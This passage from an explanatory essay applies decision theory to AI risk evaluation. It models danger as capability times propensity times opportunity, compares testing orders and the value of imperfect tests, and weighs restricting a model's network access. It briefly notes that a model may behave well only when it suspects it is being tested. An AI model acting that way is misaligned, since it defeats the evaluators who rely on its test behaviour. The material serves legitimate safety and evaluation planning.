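A very low threshold also makes disagreements about P and O less important. Suppose a sceptic thinks r is 0.1%, 1/25 of the analyst's figure. With C at 90%, the sceptic's probability of danger is 0.09%, still nine times the threshold. The sceptic and the analyst can support the same precaution even if they disagree about whether anyone would attempt the harm.

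This argument works only if the precaution costs much less than the harm. If the developer would have to abandon a model worth $30 billion, the threshold returns to 10%, even for a $300 billion harm. That is four times the ceiling, so proof of capability alone could not justify abandoning the model. The same test result may still be a good reason to add monitoring.

Testing for a capability is also more useful when the capability is still in doubt. In the running example, a positive capability result can change the decision only if the threshold lies between 2.25% and 2.5%. If the probability of C had been 1%, the probability of danger would have started at 0.025%, and a positive result could have changed the decision for any threshold between 0.025% and 2.5%.

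### The cheapest order for testing all three

An analyst who can run several tests can stop as soon as one of them refutes a conjunct, so the expected cost depends on the order. Computer scientists call the task of minimizing this cost the *sequential testing problem*. The review *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives a simple rule for conditions that must all hold, which is to test them in increasing order of the test's cost divided by the probability that the condition is false.

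Suppose a capability test costs $1 million, a propensity test $4 million and an audit of the model's opportunity $2 million.

| Conjunct | Cost of test | Probability of failing | Cost / probability of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Propensity | 4 | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| Capability | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The best order is therefore O, P, C. The audit always takes place and costs 2. Half the time it finds that the opportunity exists, and the analyst goes on to pay 4 for the propensity test. The analyst reaches the capability test only if both O and P hold, which has a probability of 2.5%. The expected cost is:

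2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.025 × 1 = 4.025

Starting with the cheapest test is a natural mistake. The order C, P, O has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.045 × 2, or 4.69. 90% of the time, the analyst finds the capability and must then run the expensive propensity test.

To see why the rule works, consider two consecutive tests. Let the first take effort a and fail with probability f, and let the second take effort b and fail with probability g. The expected effort is a + (1 − f)b in this order and b + (1 − g)a in the reverse order. The original order takes no more effort than the reverse when ag ≤ bf, or equivalently a / f ≤ b / g. Swapping any neighbouring pair that breaks the rule therefore lowers the expected effort, so the best order has no such pair.

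| Order | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| O, P, C | 4.025 |
| P, O, C | 4.125 |
| P, C, O | 4.14 |
| O, C, P | 4.3 |
| C, O, P | 4.6 |
| C, P, O | 4.69 |

The choice between testing O or P first is close. If the audit cost slightly more than $2.1 million, P would come first. Putting capability last is a safer conclusion, because its test would have to cost less than $0.4 million to come first.

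The rule assumes that the tests are perfect, that the conjuncts are independent and that the analyst can run the tests in any order. The last assumption may fail in practice. A test of whether a model would carry out a long attack is hard to interpret if the model lacks the skill to get far, so the analyst may need the capability result first. The best remaining order is then O, C, P, at a cost of 4.3. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order under general restrictions of this kind is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The same is true when the conjuncts depend on one another. With only three conjuncts, though, an analyst can calculate the cost of all six orders and pick the lowest.

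Choosing which conjunct to test is harder when several routes lead to the same harm, such as a break-in or a trick played on employees. The conditions within each route are joined by "and", and the routes are joined by "or", so refuting one condition may not rule out the danger. Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026), in *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation*, study formulas of this general kind whose conditions are dependent. They prove that calculating the lowest expected cost of testing is at least as hard as counting every way a logical formula can be true. They also offer a search method that finds the best plan for formulas of moderate size. A developer with many overlapping routes has no shortcut as simple as dividing the cost of testing each condition by its probability of failing.

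### What an imperfect test is worth

Real tests can give wrong results, especially propensity tests, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose that 60% of badly disposed models and 40% of well-disposed ones misbehave in a propensity test. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Observing it raises P from 5% to 7.3%, and the probability of danger from 2.25% to about 3.3%, still far below the 45% ceiling.

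The analyst can compare such a test with others by calculating its *value of information*, which is how much it lowers the expected total of losses and precaution costs. For a harm of $1 billion, the threshold is 3%. Without a test, the developer releases the model and faces an expected loss of $22.5 million. A perfect propensity test has a 5% chance of showing that P holds, in which case the developer delays the release at a cost of $30 million. Otherwise, there is no danger and no delay. The test lowers the expected total to $1.5 million, so it is worth $21 million.

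The table compares this with the other tests. The realistic audit finds an existing opportunity 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 8% of the time.

| Test | Cost | Value if perfect | Value of a realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Propensity | $4 million | $21 million | $1.2 million |
| Opportunity | $2 million | $7.5 million | $4.8 million |

A perfect propensity test would be by far the best purchase, but the realistic one costs more than three times what it is worth. The audit is worth more than twice its cost, even though a perfect audit would be worth only a tenth as much as a perfect propensity test. The capability test has no value at this threshold, however accurate it is, because no result would change the decision.

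Palmer and Richardson set an upper limit on the value of information by imagining an oracle that always knows whether the event will happen. With the oracle, the developer would pay for the delay only in the 2.25% of cases where the harm was coming. The oracle would be worth $21.8 million for this decision, so no programme of tests can be worth more than that, whichever conjuncts it covers.

An analyst can also work out in advance when to stop testing. According to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. For the realistic audit, the thresholds are a probability of danger of about 1.4% and 3.8%, if the difference between them comes from uncertainty about O. Below 1.4%, a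 positive result is too unlikely to justify spending the $2 million. Above 3.8%, the developer should delay the release without waiting for the audit. The current probability of 2.25% is between the two thresholds.

The result of one test can change the value of another. If an audit established with certainty that the opportunity exists, the probability of danger would rise to 4.5% and the delay would become worthwhile. A perfect capability test would then have a 10% chance of refuting C and saving the $30 million, so it would be worth $3 million. The same test was worth nothing before the audit, so a developer who rejected it then should now buy it.

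### Reducing opportunity instead of testing it

The developer may be able to lower the danger without learning more about the model. Removing network connections and tightening permissions might cut O from 50% to 5%. The probability of danger would then fall to 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.2%, which is below all three thresholds.

For the $1 billion harm, this cut lowers the expected loss by about $20 million, almost as much as a perfect propensity test would be worth, and no such test exists. The cut also lowers the highest probability of danger that propensity evidence can support, from 45% to 4.5%. The misbehaviour that earlier raised the probability of danger to 3.3% would raise it to only about 0.33%.

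Cutting P from 5% to 0.5% would reduce danger by the same amount, since a tenfold reduction in any conjunct divides the product by ten. But the result would be harder to check. An engineer can test a network barrier by trying to get past it, whereas a developer who has retrained a model would have to confirm the change with the kind of propensity test that has a ratio of 1.5.

Restricting the model's access also reduces the useful work it can do. The restriction may fail, but even with a 10% probability that it does nothing, the probability of danger would be about 0.43%, below the 1% threshold. The developer could reasonably restrict the model first and then spend the audit money on checking whether the restriction works.

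### Where evaluation effort goes now

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe AI evaluation as having "predominantly focused on measuring capabilities". They add that much of the existing work on propensities concerns bias about traits such as gender and race, or a tendency to produce harmful text. That work is useful for other purposes, but it does little to help estimate whether a model would attack a network.

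Developers' policies also emphasise capability. In the frameworks Jackson and colleagues examined, seven developers defined their hacking thresholds by what a model can do, while Meta started from harmful outcomes and worked back to the capabilities needed to cause them. Jackson and colleagues criticise many of the thresholds for relying solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios.

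Neither description gives the number of tests or the amount of money, so they do not show how large the imbalance is. Both date from early 2026, and the balance may have improved since. AISI's supply-chain tests and OpenAI's simulations of office work came later and measured propensity directly, and METR has examined all three conditions at once.

Some of the imbalance makes sense, because a capability test has a clear measure of success and can be repeated cheaply on each new model, whereas researchers are still working out how to measure a propensity. When a model very probably has an ability, however, the example suggests moving money from further capability tests to audits of opportunity and better propensity tests. Improving a propensity test may be a better use of money than running the present one more often, because repeated runs share the same weaknesses.

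Capability is still worth testing, because the 90% in the example came from earlier capability tests and applies to only one model and one harm. A good propensity test also needs a capability measurement, since Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance best when they combined propensity and capability.

A more serious harm can reverse the ranking. Suppose the same model has only a 1% probability of being able to disable a national power grid, while P and O stay at 5% and 50%. The ceilings are then 2.5% for capability evidence, 0.5% for propensity evidence and 0.05% for opportunity evidence. If the action threshold is 1%, only a capability test could justify the precaution.
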